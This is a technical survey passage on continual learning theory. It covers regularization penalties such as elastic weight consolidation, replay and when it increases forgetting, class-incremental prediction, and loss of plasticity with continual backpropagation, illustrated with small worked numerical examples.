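In linear regression the loss is quadratic, so the second-order Taylor expansion is exact and any error comes from dropping the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. For example, a model with two weights could have the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² on task 1 and (w₁ − 2)² on task 2. Training on task 1 from zero reaches the solution (1, 1).

The full penalty for task 1 is (δ₁ + δ₂)², where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the two weights since task 1. This is the task 1 loss written in terms of those changes. The diagonal version is δ₁² + δ₂². The table shows the result of each penalty after task 2.

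| Penalty | Weights | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal, weight 1 | (1.5, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal, weight 3 | (1.25, 1) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Full, any positive weight | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With a diagonal penalty of weight 1, the model both forgets task 1 and underlearns task 2. Changing the penalty's weight only shifts the loss from one task to the other. To reach (2, 0), the model must raise w₁ by 1 and lower w₂ by 1. These changes cancel out on task 1, so the full penalty is zero, but the diagonal penalty is 2 because it penalizes each change separately.

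For linear regression, a penalty that uses the full matrix guarantees zero loss on every task the learner has seen, whatever their order, if the tasks are jointly realizable. If the tasks conflict, this penalty with weight 1 still gives the same weights as joint training, because adding it is the same as adding the old loss. The learner has to store the full matrix.

Someone who trains only a linear readout on frozen, pretrained features could store the matrix. With 2,000 features and one output, it has 4 million entries, and there is no penalty strength to tune. The guarantee no longer holds once the features change. It also concerns squared error, so it does not carry over directly to classifiers without task labels. In that setting, elastic weight consolidation did no better on Split MNIST than using no remedy for forgetting.

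### Counting the first task twice

For a third task learned after tasks A and B, Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe using either a separate penalty around the solution to each earlier task or a single penalty that combines them. Huszár showed that separate penalties give task A too much influence. The weights after task B already reflect the penalty around task A's solution, so penalizing around both solutions counts task A's data twice.

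The size of the error is easy to see in a model with one weight. Suppose three tasks have the losses w², (w − 6)² and (w − 6)². Joint training gives w = 4, the average of the three tasks' solutions. A sequential learner is at 0 after the first task and at 3 after the second. If training on the third task includes penalties around both 0 and 3, the learner stays at 3. In effect, the first task has three times as much influence as the second.

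Huszár's correction uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights and weighted by the summed curvatures of all earlier tasks. In this example, it minimises (w − 6)² + 2(w − 3)², which gives w = 4, the same result as joint training. The storage it needs also stays constant as tasks accumulate. Practitioners who tune λ separately for each task may never notice the bias, because a larger λ for later tasks can offset it.

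### Between the diagonal and the full matrix

In the two-weight example, task 1 constrains only one direction, so the full penalty needs only one stored vector, (1, 1). The diagonal penalty also stores two numbers, so it failed because it stored the wrong numbers rather than too few.

Li, Wu and Braverman, in *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization*, studied how many vectors such a penalty needs. Their learner faces two linear regression tasks with noisy labels but the same underlying rule. They measure its excess risk, the total expected loss on fresh data from both tasks minus the lowest possible total. Using more vectors lowers the excess risk, and with enough of them the learner performs about as well as one trained on both tasks jointly.

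For any k well below the number of weights, there are tasks on which every penalty built from k vectors leaves the excess risk above a fixed constant. The first of these tasks depends equally on k + 1 perpendicular directions, so k vectors leave at least one combination of them unprotected. Li, Wu and Braverman also showed that training with no penalty, or with one that is equally stiff for all weights, can cause catastrophic forgetting on pairs of tasks that joint training solves.

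Their theory suggests how many directions to keep. In the simplest version, each example involves one weight. With n examples per task, it is enough to protect the weights that appear with a probability of at least 1/n, which are those expected to appear at least once. For a task with 10,000 examples, weights that appear less often than once in 10,000 examples need no protection. Finding the main directions exactly takes a lot of computation in a neural network, so the researchers propose a compressed approximation. Their results extend to networks only in the lazy regime, where the features barely change.

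### Does it help to treat weights differently?

The simplest penalty, known as isotropic or L2 regularization, discourages changes to every weight equally. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rejected it after an experiment on Permuted MNIST in which it protected the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. In several later experiments, it performed about as well as weighted penalties.

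Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, worked out when a diagonal penalty can do better than an isotropic one. They assume the inputs are independent random numbers with equal variance and one linear rule generates the labels of all tasks. The isotropic penalty is the best of all diagonal penalties exactly when every weight starts equally far from its correct value. If only a few weights need to change, a suitable diagonal penalty can be better by an arbitrarily large factor, even on a single task without noise.

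Karpel and Soudry's result only weakly supports elastic weight consolidation. The best-performing penalty constrains every weight except the few that need to change, so using it requires knowing those weights in advance. Elastic weight consolidation instead uses Fisher information, which measures how much each weight mattered to old tasks. In their model every input has the same variance, so the Fisher diagonal would be nearly uniform and the method would reduce to the isotropic penalty. Their result favours the isotropic penalty as the default unless a practitioner has independent reason to expect changes in only a few weights.

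### How strong should the penalty be?

With an isotropic penalty, only the strength can be chosen. *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023), by the same three researchers, showed that for two tasks a stronger penalty reduces forgetting but increases intransigence. For long sequences of tasks, the best strength depends on whether the labels contain noise.

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, covered the case without noise, for jointly realizable tasks in random order. Their learner minimises half the squared error on the current task plus (λ/2)‖w − wₜ₋₁‖². Let R bound the size of each task's inputs and let w* be a joint solution. If the weights start at zero and the learner uses the fixed strength λ = R²(ln k − 1) throughout, its expected loss after k fits is at most

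5R²‖w*‖² ln k / k.

At this strength, a fit removes at most a share 1/ln k of the error in any direction. With 100 fits, that is 22%.

A strength that rises during training removes the logarithm. At step t, the schedule is

λₜ = (13R²/3) · (k + 1)/(k − t + 2),

and the bound becomes 20R²‖w*‖²/(k + 1). Over 100 fits, the strength starts at about 4R², is still only about 8R² halfway through, and ends near 219R². The learner therefore stays flexible for most of the sequence and stiffens sharply at the end. At that length, the schedule's bound is only slightly better than the fixed penalty's, 0.20 against 0.23 in units of R²‖w*‖². At 1,000 fits it is 0.02 against 0.035.

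Stopping training early has an effect similar to a penalty, and both bounds also hold for a learner that takes a limited number of gradient steps on each task. With a step size of 0.01/R² and 100 tasks, the fixed rule gives about 24 steps per task. The rising schedule corresponds to fewer steps as the sequence goes on. Both rules require knowing the number of tasks in advance.

Levinstein and colleagues left open whether a learner needs any penalty to reach the rate of 1/k. The proof of June 2026 showed that plain sequential training of a linear model reaches the same rate without one. The schedule from Levinstein and colleagues is still a safe choice in the worst case, but their theorem no longer gives a reason to expect a penalty to help. They also proved that no schedule of isotropic penalties can beat 1/k in the worst case, even counting only the loss on tasks already seen. A penalty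 that uses the full matrix brings that loss to zero.

Noise gives a better reason for a strong penalty. Suppose every task provides a noisy estimate of the same single weight, and each fit moves the weight a fraction η of the way to the new estimate. With η = 1, the learner keeps only the latest estimate and all its noise. A small η averages over many tasks, but if it is too small, the weight stays close to its starting point. If the squared starting error equals the variance of one estimate, the best η for 100 tasks is about 0.03. The expected squared error is then about 1.7% of that variance, compared with 100% for η = 1 and 1% for the plain average of all the estimates.

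Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* that the same trade-off determines the best fixed strength for models with many weights and random, independent inputs. If the labels are noisy, or if each task's rule varies randomly around a common average, the best strength for T tasks grows as T/ln T. Without a penalty, label noise leaves an error that persists however many tasks arrive. With neither noise nor variation between tasks, the best strength tends to zero.

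| Assumptions | Strength for T tasks | Change from 10 to 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case inputs, exact labels, random order | proportional to ln T − 1 | 4.5 times stronger |
| Random inputs, exact labels, one rule | tends to zero | stays near zero |
| Random inputs, noisy labels or varying rules | proportional to T/ln T | about 33 times stronger |

The first row comes from a worst-case guarantee and the other two come from exact average-case formulas, so they do not contradict each other. A practitioner with noisy labels has more reason to follow the last row.

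Karpel and colleagues suggest tuning the regularization strength on 10 tasks and multiplying it by 100 for 1,000 tasks. They ignore the logarithm because other, unknown terms inside it may matter more. Karpel and Soudry give a matching rule for early stopping, in which the best step size shrinks as ln T/T. They keep the logarithm, so they would divide the step size by about 33 when going from 10 to 1,000 tasks. The full formula gives a factor between 33 and 100 when the signal in each task is strong compared with the noise, and a smaller factor when it is weak.

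The experiments support the scaling but hardly test forgetting. In the January paper, Karpel and colleagues trained linear models and small networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Every task used the same 500 images and only the errors in the labels changed, whereas in a real sequence the images would change from task to task. The best regularization strength grew roughly as predicted, although its value did not match the formula. Most of the mismatch disappeared when they removed the correlations between pixels.

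The scaling also depends on the tasks varying around a fixed average. Karpel and Soudry give a counterexample in which the correct rule follows a sine wave over time, and the evaluation covers only tasks at the same point in the cycle as the latest one. The best step size then does not shrink to zero as the sequence grows, because the learner has to keep following the changes. A service whose users' preferences change with the seasons should therefore not keep weakening its updates each year.

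A fixed strength is also not the best option when noise is the main problem. In the one-weight example, a learner that moves 1/t of the way at step t ends at the plain average of the estimates. Huszár's single penalty does this automatically, because its total curvature grows with every task. According to Levinstein and colleagues, *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) similarly proposes a penalty matrix proportional to the sum of the earlier tasks' covariances. But the 2024 analysis requires the tasks' inputs to vary along the same directions, which rules out the interference that causes forgetting in the noiseless theory.

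None of these rules has a guarantee that extends to deep networks. Schliserman and colleagues' four-weight model can keep failing indefinitely even with a vanishingly weak isotropic penalty.

### Old tasks as exact constraints

A penalty allows some damage to old tasks if the new one gains enough. Peng and colleagues' Ideal Continual Learner prevents this damage by searching only among the weights that solve every earlier task. If the tasks are jointly realizable, the weights that remain after each task are exactly those that minimise the joint training loss, for any positive importance given to each task.

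For most models nobody knows how to compute this set of weights. In linear regression, it is enough to keep one solution and a matrix K whose columns are the free directions, the perpendicular unit vectors along which the weights can move without affecting any old task. Orthogonal gradient descent, a method from 2020, uses these directions during ordinary training. If h is the gradient of the new task's loss and γ is the step size, the update is

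w ← w − γKKᵀh.

Multiplying by KKᵀ removes the part of the gradient that would change predictions on old tasks. In the two-weight example, the only free direction after task 1 is (1, −1), scaled to length 1. At (1, 1) the gradient of task 2 is (−2, 0), and the projection turns it into (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.5, the weights move to (1.5, 0.5), then to (1.75, 0.25), and approach (2, 0). The loss on task 1 is zero at every step. Peng and colleagues proved that in linear regression the method always converges to weights that fit the new task as well as possible without changing predictions on old tasks.

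They also connect this update to several methods for deep networks, published between 2019 and 2022, that apply a similar projection to each layer separately. If every change to the first layer's weights is perpendicular to all the old inputs, that layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same. The second layer then receives the same inputs as before, so the same argument applies to each later layer. An exact projection would therefore preserve even a nonlinear network's answers on all its old training examples, though not necessarily on new examples from the old tasks.

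Exact projection is rarely practical because the free directions run out. A layer with 500 inputs has only 500 independent directions, and thousands of images will usually use nearly all of them at least slightly. Practical methods protect only the most heavily used directions and accept some forgetting along the others. The main choice is therefore how many directions to protect. Li, Wu and Braverman's threshold of 1/n is a starting point, but their guarantee covers linear regression, not separate projections in the layers of a deep network.

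Exact constraints handle noise poorly, even in a linear model. With 1,000 weights and 50 independent examples per task, they fix every weight after 20 tasks. If the labels were noisy, the model has fitted their errors exactly and can't use later data to correct them. When tasks conflict, the model always keeps the earliest task's solution. In the one-weight example with solutions 0, 6 and 6, the constrained learner stays at 0, while a correctly weighted penalty reaches 4. Exact constraints therefore suit clean data and tasks that share a solution, and a penalty is safer when either condition is in doubt.

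## What replay can guarantee, and which examples to store

Replay computes the loss on old tasks directly, rather than approximating it with a regularization penalty, but only on the few examples the learner has kept. ICML's 2021 workshop asked for the smallest set of examples that minimises forgetting. Theorists have since worked out roughly how many are enough in the worst case. They have also found that storing a few examples can increase forgetting, and that the best choice of which to store can depend on future tasks.

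### The replay algorithm

A basic replay learner has a memory with a fixed number of slots, each holding one old input and its correct answer. Reservoir sampling is a common way to fill it. The learner saves every example until the memory is full. After that, it saves the nth example with a probability equal to the number of slots divided by n, and overwrites a random slot. With 200 slots, it saves the 1,000th example with probability 1/5. Every example seen so far is then equally likely to be in memory, so tasks with more examples take up more slots. GDumb instead keeps the classes in memory balanced.

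At each training step, the learner draws one batch from the new task and another from memory, then takes a gradient step on the new loss plus the replay loss weighted by λ, as in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). Peng and colleagues average the loss within each task before adding the losses together, so an old task with 10 stored examples counts as much as a new one with 10,000. Pooling all the examples would give the old task a thousandth of the new task's weight.

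In the generative mixture model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, if both components are correct, the best fit gives the old component a weight equal to the share of old data in the training set. If a fifth of the data is old, that weight is one fifth. In the same model, mixing the old component into the model's side of the training objective while the data stay entirely new does not change the optimum, so the old behaviour still disappears.

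### How well a random sample represents an old task

For fixed weights, a random sample of old data gives a good estimate of the loss on that data. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average over s random examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2s)) of the expected loss with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.21 for 40 examples and 0.021 for 4,000.

Training complicates this because it chooses weights that do well on the stored examples in particular. A guarantee therefore has to limit the error for all possible weights at once. Peng and colleagues proved one for the case where a single setting of the weights minimises the expected loss on every task. Any weights that minimise the replay objective then have a total expected loss close to the lowest possible. Each old task adds an error of order

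√(n ln n / s),

where n is the number of weights and s is the number of examples stored for that task. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 weights would need about 690,000 stored examples per task to bring this error down to 0.1. The bound therefore says almost nothing about memories of realistic size.

The bound suggests dividing the memory equally among the old tasks. Because 1/√s falls more slowly as s grows, equal shares give the smallest total error. With 100 slots and two old tasks, the sum of 1/√s is 0.28 for an even split and 0.42 for a split of 90 and 10. But the bound is the same for any independent random sample, so it doesn't help in choosing which examples to store.

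Researchers disagreed about whether small memories cause overfitting in practice. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected that they would. Chaudhry and others reported in 2019 that even one stored example per class improved performance, although the network memorised it. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) found in *Rehearsal revealed* that networks trained with replay tended to stay in a region of low loss on the old task but risked overfitting the stored examples.

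### When replay increases forgetting

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) showed that replay can do harm even in linear regression with exact labels and one set of weights that solves both tasks. A model with three weights, all starting at 0, is enough to see why. The old task has two examples, A with input (1, 0, 0) and B with input (0.3, 0.3, 0.9), both with answer 0, so the starting weights already solve it. The new task has one example, with input (0, 0, 1) and answer 1. The weights (0, −3, 1) solve both tasks.

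| Stored | Weights after the new task | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.81 |
| A | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.81 |
| B | (−1.5, −1.5, 1) | 2.25 | 0 |
| A and B | (0, −3, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, training changes only the third weight, which affects B but not A. If B is in memory, training also has to bring the prediction for B back to 0. The smallest change that does this lowers the first two weights equally, and the first weight determines the prediction for A. Replay therefore removes the error on B but causes a larger one on A.

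Storing B does much more damage if A belongs to every old task and B to only one. With 100 old tasks, average forgetting is 0.0081 without replay and 2.25 with B in memory. As the number of tasks grows, forgetting goes to zero without replay but stays at 2.25 with it. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove their worst-case theorem with a similar construction, in which one badly chosen example makes forgetting catastrophic in the strict sense.

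Replay can increase forgetting even when the examples are chosen at random. In another construction by Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, the old task's solutions form a line that tilts about 7° away from the plane of the new task's solutions. Training on the new task moves the weights from the line to the nearest point of the plane, which is still close to the line, so the model forgets little. Replaying an old example restricts the weights to a line within the plane, which usually makes a larger angle with the old line. Forgetting peaks at 45°, so a modest increase from 7° causes more of it. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replaying one random example raises expected forgetting by at least 40% in this construction. The exact expectation is about four times the forgetting without replay. For models with many weights, there are pairs of tasks on which replay increases forgetting even when the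 number of replayed examples is a fixed fraction of the number of weights.

Replay is safe in some cases. If the model would forget nothing without replay, the stored examples already have zero loss, so replaying them changes nothing. For two tasks whose solution sets meet at angles of at least 45°, replay never increases forgetting on average over random joint solutions. The risk that replay increases forgetting is therefore greatest for tasks that are fairly similar.

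As in the linear model, forgetting in a small neural network trained on the same constructions rose with a few replayed examples and fell with more. On real digits, the result depended on the tasks. Replay always helped when a network learned 0 against 1 and then 6 against 7. When it learned 0 against 6 and then 1 against 7, two stored examples increased forgetting, and replay helped only with four or more.

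### When the tasks follow different rules

In these examples, one rule solves every task. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, let each task have its own linear rule, with random inputs and no label noise. They measure forgetting as the rise in expected loss on fresh data. Suppose two rules of length 1 are a distance D apart, and each task has n examples. For a model with p weights that keeps m old examples and continues from its previous weights, expected forgetting is

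(n/p) · (1 + m/(p − n − m − 1)) · D² − (n/(p − m)) · (1 − n/p).

The table gives its value for 1,000 weights and 400 examples per task. A negative number means that training on the new task improved performance on the old one.

| Old examples stored | Similar rules (D² = 0.1) | Perpendicular rules (D² = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.56 |
| 100 | −0.22 | 0.69 |
| 200 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| 400 | −0.28 | 2.01 |

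Every stored example helps when the two rules are similar, but when they are perpendicular, storing the entire old dataset more than triples forgetting. The model then has to use only 1,000 weights to fit 800 examples that follow two different rules. It can fit them, but the resulting weights predict badly on fresh data.

If D is zero, the formula's value always falls as m grows. This does not contradict the results of Mahdaviyeh and colleagues, because their cases where replay does harm depend on specially arranged inputs, while the inputs here vary equally in all directions.

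Replay matters less in a larger model. With 10,000 weights and perpendicular rules, forgetting is about 0.04 whether the learner stores none of the examples or all of them. But such a model learns very little from 400 examples, so it has little to forget.

Someone with limited hardware therefore has to choose between storing more images and using a larger network. Banayeeanzade and colleagues divided a fixed amount of memory between the two. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56.6% when nearly all of the memory was used for images, 63.8% when all of it was used for the network, and 71.9% when 60% was used for images. On three other benchmarks, the best split they tried gave 40% to images.

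### Replaying during the new task or after it

Most replay methods mix old examples with the new ones. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this with finishing the new task and then training on each old task's stored examples in turn. The analysis uses a similar linear model and assumes that the learner has never trained on the stored examples, though in practice it usually has.

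For two tasks, mixing causes more forgetting than replaying afterwards exactly when

(ξ₁D² + ξ₂σ²) / ‖w₁‖² > 1,

where σ is the noise level, w₁ is the old task's rule, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are positive constants that depend on the sizes of the model, datasets and memory. Dissimilar tasks and noisy labels therefore favour replaying afterwards. Deng and colleagues also prove that it is better for any number of tasks with perpendicular rules, if the number of weights is of order T⁴n²M² for T tasks and M memory slots. With five tasks, 24 examples per task and 24 slots, that is about 200 million weights. Their simulation showed the same advantage for dissimilar tasks with only 500.

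For deep networks, they propose a hybrid that replays most old tasks alongside the new one, then returns to the old task whose gradients are least like the new task's. They tested it on sequences of five tasks from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and told the network which task each test image came from. The table gives percentages, and its first column of figures equals final accuracy plus four fifths of forgetting.

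| Data and method | Accuracy just after learning a task | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, mixed replay | 71.7 | 13.3 | 61.1 |
| Original images, hybrid | 71.0 | 9.6 | 63.3 |
| One task corrupted, mixed replay | 64.9 | 15.2 | 52.7 |
| One task corrupted, hybrid | 56.6 | 1.9 | 55.1 |

The hybrid had the higher final accuracy in both cases. On the corrupted sequence, it cut forgetting by 13 points but raised final accuracy by only 2.4 points, because the network did worse on each task to begin with. Final accuracy rose more on a sequence of 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, from 68.0% to 72.3%.

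### Classes that never appear together

Preventing forgetting is not enough in the class-incremental setting. A network could remember perfectly how to tell 0 from 1 and 6 from 7 and still have no basis for telling 1 from 7.

Kim and others separated the two problems in 2022, as Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, explain. If each class belongs to exactly one task, the probability that input x belongs to class j of task t is

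P(class j of task t | x) = P(class j | x, task t) × P(task t | x).

The factor P(class j | x, task t) is the within-task prediction, which is all a model needs in the task-incremental setting. The factor P(task t | x) identifies the task.

Suppose the image is a 1. The network gives the pair 0 and 1 a probability of 30% and the pair 6 and 7 a probability of 60%. Within the first pair, it gives 1 a probability of 98%, and within the second, it gives 7 a probability of 90%. The overall probability of a 1 is then 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29, while that of a 7 is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The network therefore classifies the image as a 7, even though its ability to tell 0 from 1 has not declined.

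The formula is only the chain rule of probability, but Kim and others proved that class-incremental accuracy is good if and only if both factors are accurate, and that identifying the task is closely tied to detecting unfamiliar inputs. If each task's model can recognise inputs unlike its training data, comparing the models shows which task an image belongs to. Conversely, a system that identifies tasks well can treat an input as unfamiliar to any task to which it gives a low probability. The theorem does not show how to make both factors accurate without old data.

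Stored examples help because they let the network compare old classes with new ones directly, but it may need many of them. *Head collapse, features stay* (2026) reports that even a tiny memory keeps the old classes separable in a network's internal features, but that keeping the output layer accurate takes a much larger one. This fits Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that a new linear readout recovers most of the lost accuracy.

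### Matching joint training with frozen features

Momeni and Liu report a method that matches joint training without storing any examples. It passes each input through a large pretrained network whose weights never change, and then through a fixed random transformation that makes the classes easier to separate. It records the average of the resulting features for each class, and a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary within a class. It assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average, giving less weight to directions in which features vary a lot within classes. This is a version of linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method.

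The learner can update these averages and the matrix one example at a time. The result does not depend on the order of the tasks, and adding a class does not change the averages of the others. In the formula's terms, each class is its own task, so within-task prediction is trivial. The learner detects unfamiliar inputs by their distance from the class average.

The table gives final accuracy in percent on four text-classification datasets, divided into seven to ten tasks. All methods use the same pretrained language model.

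| Method | CLINC | Banking | DBpedia | HWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 42.1 | 31.8 | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 45.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 34.0 |
| VAG, which replays generated text | 76.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Nearest class average | 83.6 | 71.1 | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 93.7 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 86.4 |
| With random transformations, combining several models | 96.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
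| Joint training | 95.3 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain over the nearest class average comes from the covariance matrix. Joint training here means fine-tuning the pretrained model on all classes at once. The full method beats joint training on three of the four datasets, so joint training is not an upper limit. On images, with the larger of two pretrained networks, the method came within 0.1 points of joint training on CIFAR-10 and on a set of car photographs. It fell 1.5 points short on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points short on Tiny ImageNet.

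Momeni and Liu conclude that class-incremental learning is ready for practical use. Their results support this when a pretrained network already has suitable features. None of the methods in the table stored real examples, so the comparison does not show how well ordinary replay would do with the same network. If the features are too poor for a new domain, they suggest training the network further on a large dataset from that domain before continual learning starts. Further training after that point would change the features, so the stored averages would no longer match them and the learner would need its old data again.

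### Choosing what to keep

In linear regression with exact labels and weights that fit every task, the learner should store as many linearly independent examples as the old data contain. Any weights that fit those examples also fit the rest of the old data, so any such set works. If the learner stores fewer, training on a later task could change its predictions on some old examples. The number required can approach the number of weights.

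With fewer slots, which examples are best to store depends on later tasks. In the three-weight example, storing B raised the total error from 0.81 to 2.25, so A was the better choice. If the new task instead has the input (0, 1, 0) with answer 1, the squared error on B is 0.09 with A or nothing in memory. With B in memory, the error is zero on B and 0.01 on A. B is now the better choice although the old data are the same, so no rule based only on the old data can give the better choice in both cases.

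Some practical rules therefore also use information about the new task. Momeni and Liu describe methods that favour examples near the boundary between classes, and others that replay the examples most harmed by recent updates. The second kind would pick B in the three-weight example, where B was the only example forgotten and replaying it caused the damage. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' experiments also give little support to a universal rule. When the new task was to classify digits rotated by 45°, replaying a single 4 reduced forgetting by about 3%, while replaying a single 5 made almost no difference. Replaying a 4 helped less when the rotation was 90°.

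Choosing replay examples based on what the model forgets may be safer when there are many examples from each source. *Replay on Demand* (2026) tests this on language models that continue their general training on text from a new domain. Replaying a fixed mix of old text reduced forgetting overall, but the sources the model forgot most without replay were generally still the ones it forgot most with it. Choosing old text based on how much the model was forgetting protected those sources better.

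For classification, a proof establishes how many examples are enough in the worst case. The memory bound of Chen and colleagues implies that, on the hardest tasks, no selection rule lets a single-pass learner use much less memory than random selection would. Real tasks are usually easier, and a good rule might need far fewer examples, but no one has proved that any practical rule comes close to the smallest sufficient set for a given dataset. A random sample divided equally among the tasks is a reasonable default, as long as it includes more than a handful of examples from each.

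## Loss of plasticity: when a network stops learning new tasks

The linear theory assumes that the learner fits each new task completely, however many came before, but neural networks cannot always do this. After long training on changing data, a network may learn a new task worse than it would if freshly initialised. This is called loss of plasticity, and it is separate from forgetting. A network that has lost its plasticity may still do well on everything it learned early. Schliserman and colleagues' four-weight model has the opposite problem, since it fits every new task exactly but always fails the previous one.

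Psychologists described the effect around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) made it widely known in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training networks on far longer sequences of tasks than usual.

### Thousands of tasks from ImageNet

Dohare and colleagues paired 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Each task had 1,200 training images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and 200 test images. They trained the network for 250 passes through the training images, tested it, reset its output layer and moved on to the next pair.

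The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear classifier, and at some step sizes it did worse. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) defines a plasticity gap as the network's current loss on a task minus the lowest loss its architecture could reach. This separates loss of plasticity from another possible cause of such a decline, an architecture that cannot represent the later tasks. In the ImageNet sequence the architecture stayed the same and the tasks did not get harder, so the gap must have grown.

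The second experiment used CIFAR-100, with classes arriving five at a time. The network kept training on all the classes it had seen, so forgetting was not a factor. Its accuracy would fall anyway as the number of classes grew, so the experimenters compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The old network was more accurate at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. This may be one reason practitioners retrain from scratch even when they have kept all their data.

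In the third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. The experimenters changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It also failed when the friction never changed. Performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. An agent's data change whenever its behaviour does, so reinforcement learning involves continual learning even in a fixed environment.

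Dohare and colleagues found the same decline on Permuted MNIST at a wide range of step sizes, whether the pixel permutation changed every 10,000 images or every million. Networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but still lost some. Making a network larger may not reliably protect it. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) found in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that the harm from plain training, relative to a method that preserves plasticity, grew with model size on a regression problem whose target keeps changing.

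### Why five or ten tasks were not enough

In most of these experiments, performance on new tasks improved before it declined. Early training gives a network features that help with later tasks, and this benefit can outweigh the damage for a while. On CIFAR-100, the damage began to outweigh the benefit after eight groups of classes. An experimenter who stopped after five groups would have concluded that earlier training helps.

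The amount of training also differs. Each ImageNet task took 3,000 gradient steps, so ten tasks take 30,000 steps and 2,000 tasks take 6 million. Van de Ven and Tolias's digit benchmarks stopped after five or ten tasks. Dohare and colleagues used up to 800 on Permuted MNIST, and they accept that loss of plasticity may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. The short benchmarks' results held for the sequences they tested, but nobody could extrapolate from them to longer ones.

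Dohare and colleagues estimate that a systematic study of loss of plasticity takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network, because it needs long sequences, many settings and repeated runs. They therefore did not attempt one on large language models.

Final average accuracy also makes a slow decline in learning hard to see, because it combines the effects of poor learning and forgetting. Detecting the decline requires measuring accuracy on each task just after training, and either comparing it with a fresh network's accuracy or using tasks of constant difficulty.

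### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues' remedy for loss of plasticity, continual backpropagation, adds an operation that runs in every hidden layer after each gradient step and occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a new random one.

1. It adds one to the age of each unit.
2. It updates each unit's utility u by the rule u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights.
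3. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies the count by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total passes 1, it takes the least useful of these older units, gives it new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, age and utility to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

A unit with output 0.2 and outgoing weights 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the average in step 2. A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the network's predictions until training changes those weights. Its utility is also zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it. Replacement is rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer had 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, so about one unit was replaced every 200 steps.

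With this change, the CIFAR-100 network showed no loss of plasticity. The walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps at constant friction, though only the version with a slight penalty on large weights was reliable. On the ImageNet sequence, continual backpropagation performed best over 5,000 tasks. This ranking should be treated with some caution, because the experimenters chose each method's settings by its average accuracy on the same 5,000-task problem, a practice Cha and Cho criticised. The finding that plain training fails is more certain, because it failed at every step size tested.

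The damage is also reversible. Joudaki and colleagues trained a network with plain gradient descent on 2.5 million examples of their changing regression problem, then switched to continual backpropagation for another 2.5 million. The error had been rising before the switch and began to fall after it.

Later work still renews parts of the network continually but changes which parts are reset. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found that resetting individual weights preserves plasticity in a wider variety of settings than resetting whole units. Farias and Jozefiak (2025), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, reset a unit when evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. They report that their method outperforms competing methods on several problems, and that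 it has only one hyperparameter and is not very sensitive to its value.

### Inactive and duplicate units

Inactive units are the proposed cause with the clearest mathematics. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens on every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero and they stop changing. For example, a unit that computes max(0, wx) with w = −1 cannot learn by gradient descent a task where x is always positive and the right answer is x. Setting w to 1 would solve the task, but the output and the gradient are both 0 on every example. A penalty on large weights does not help, because it shrinks w towards 0 without ever making it positive. A random reset that is equally likely to give either sign makes the unit active again half the time.

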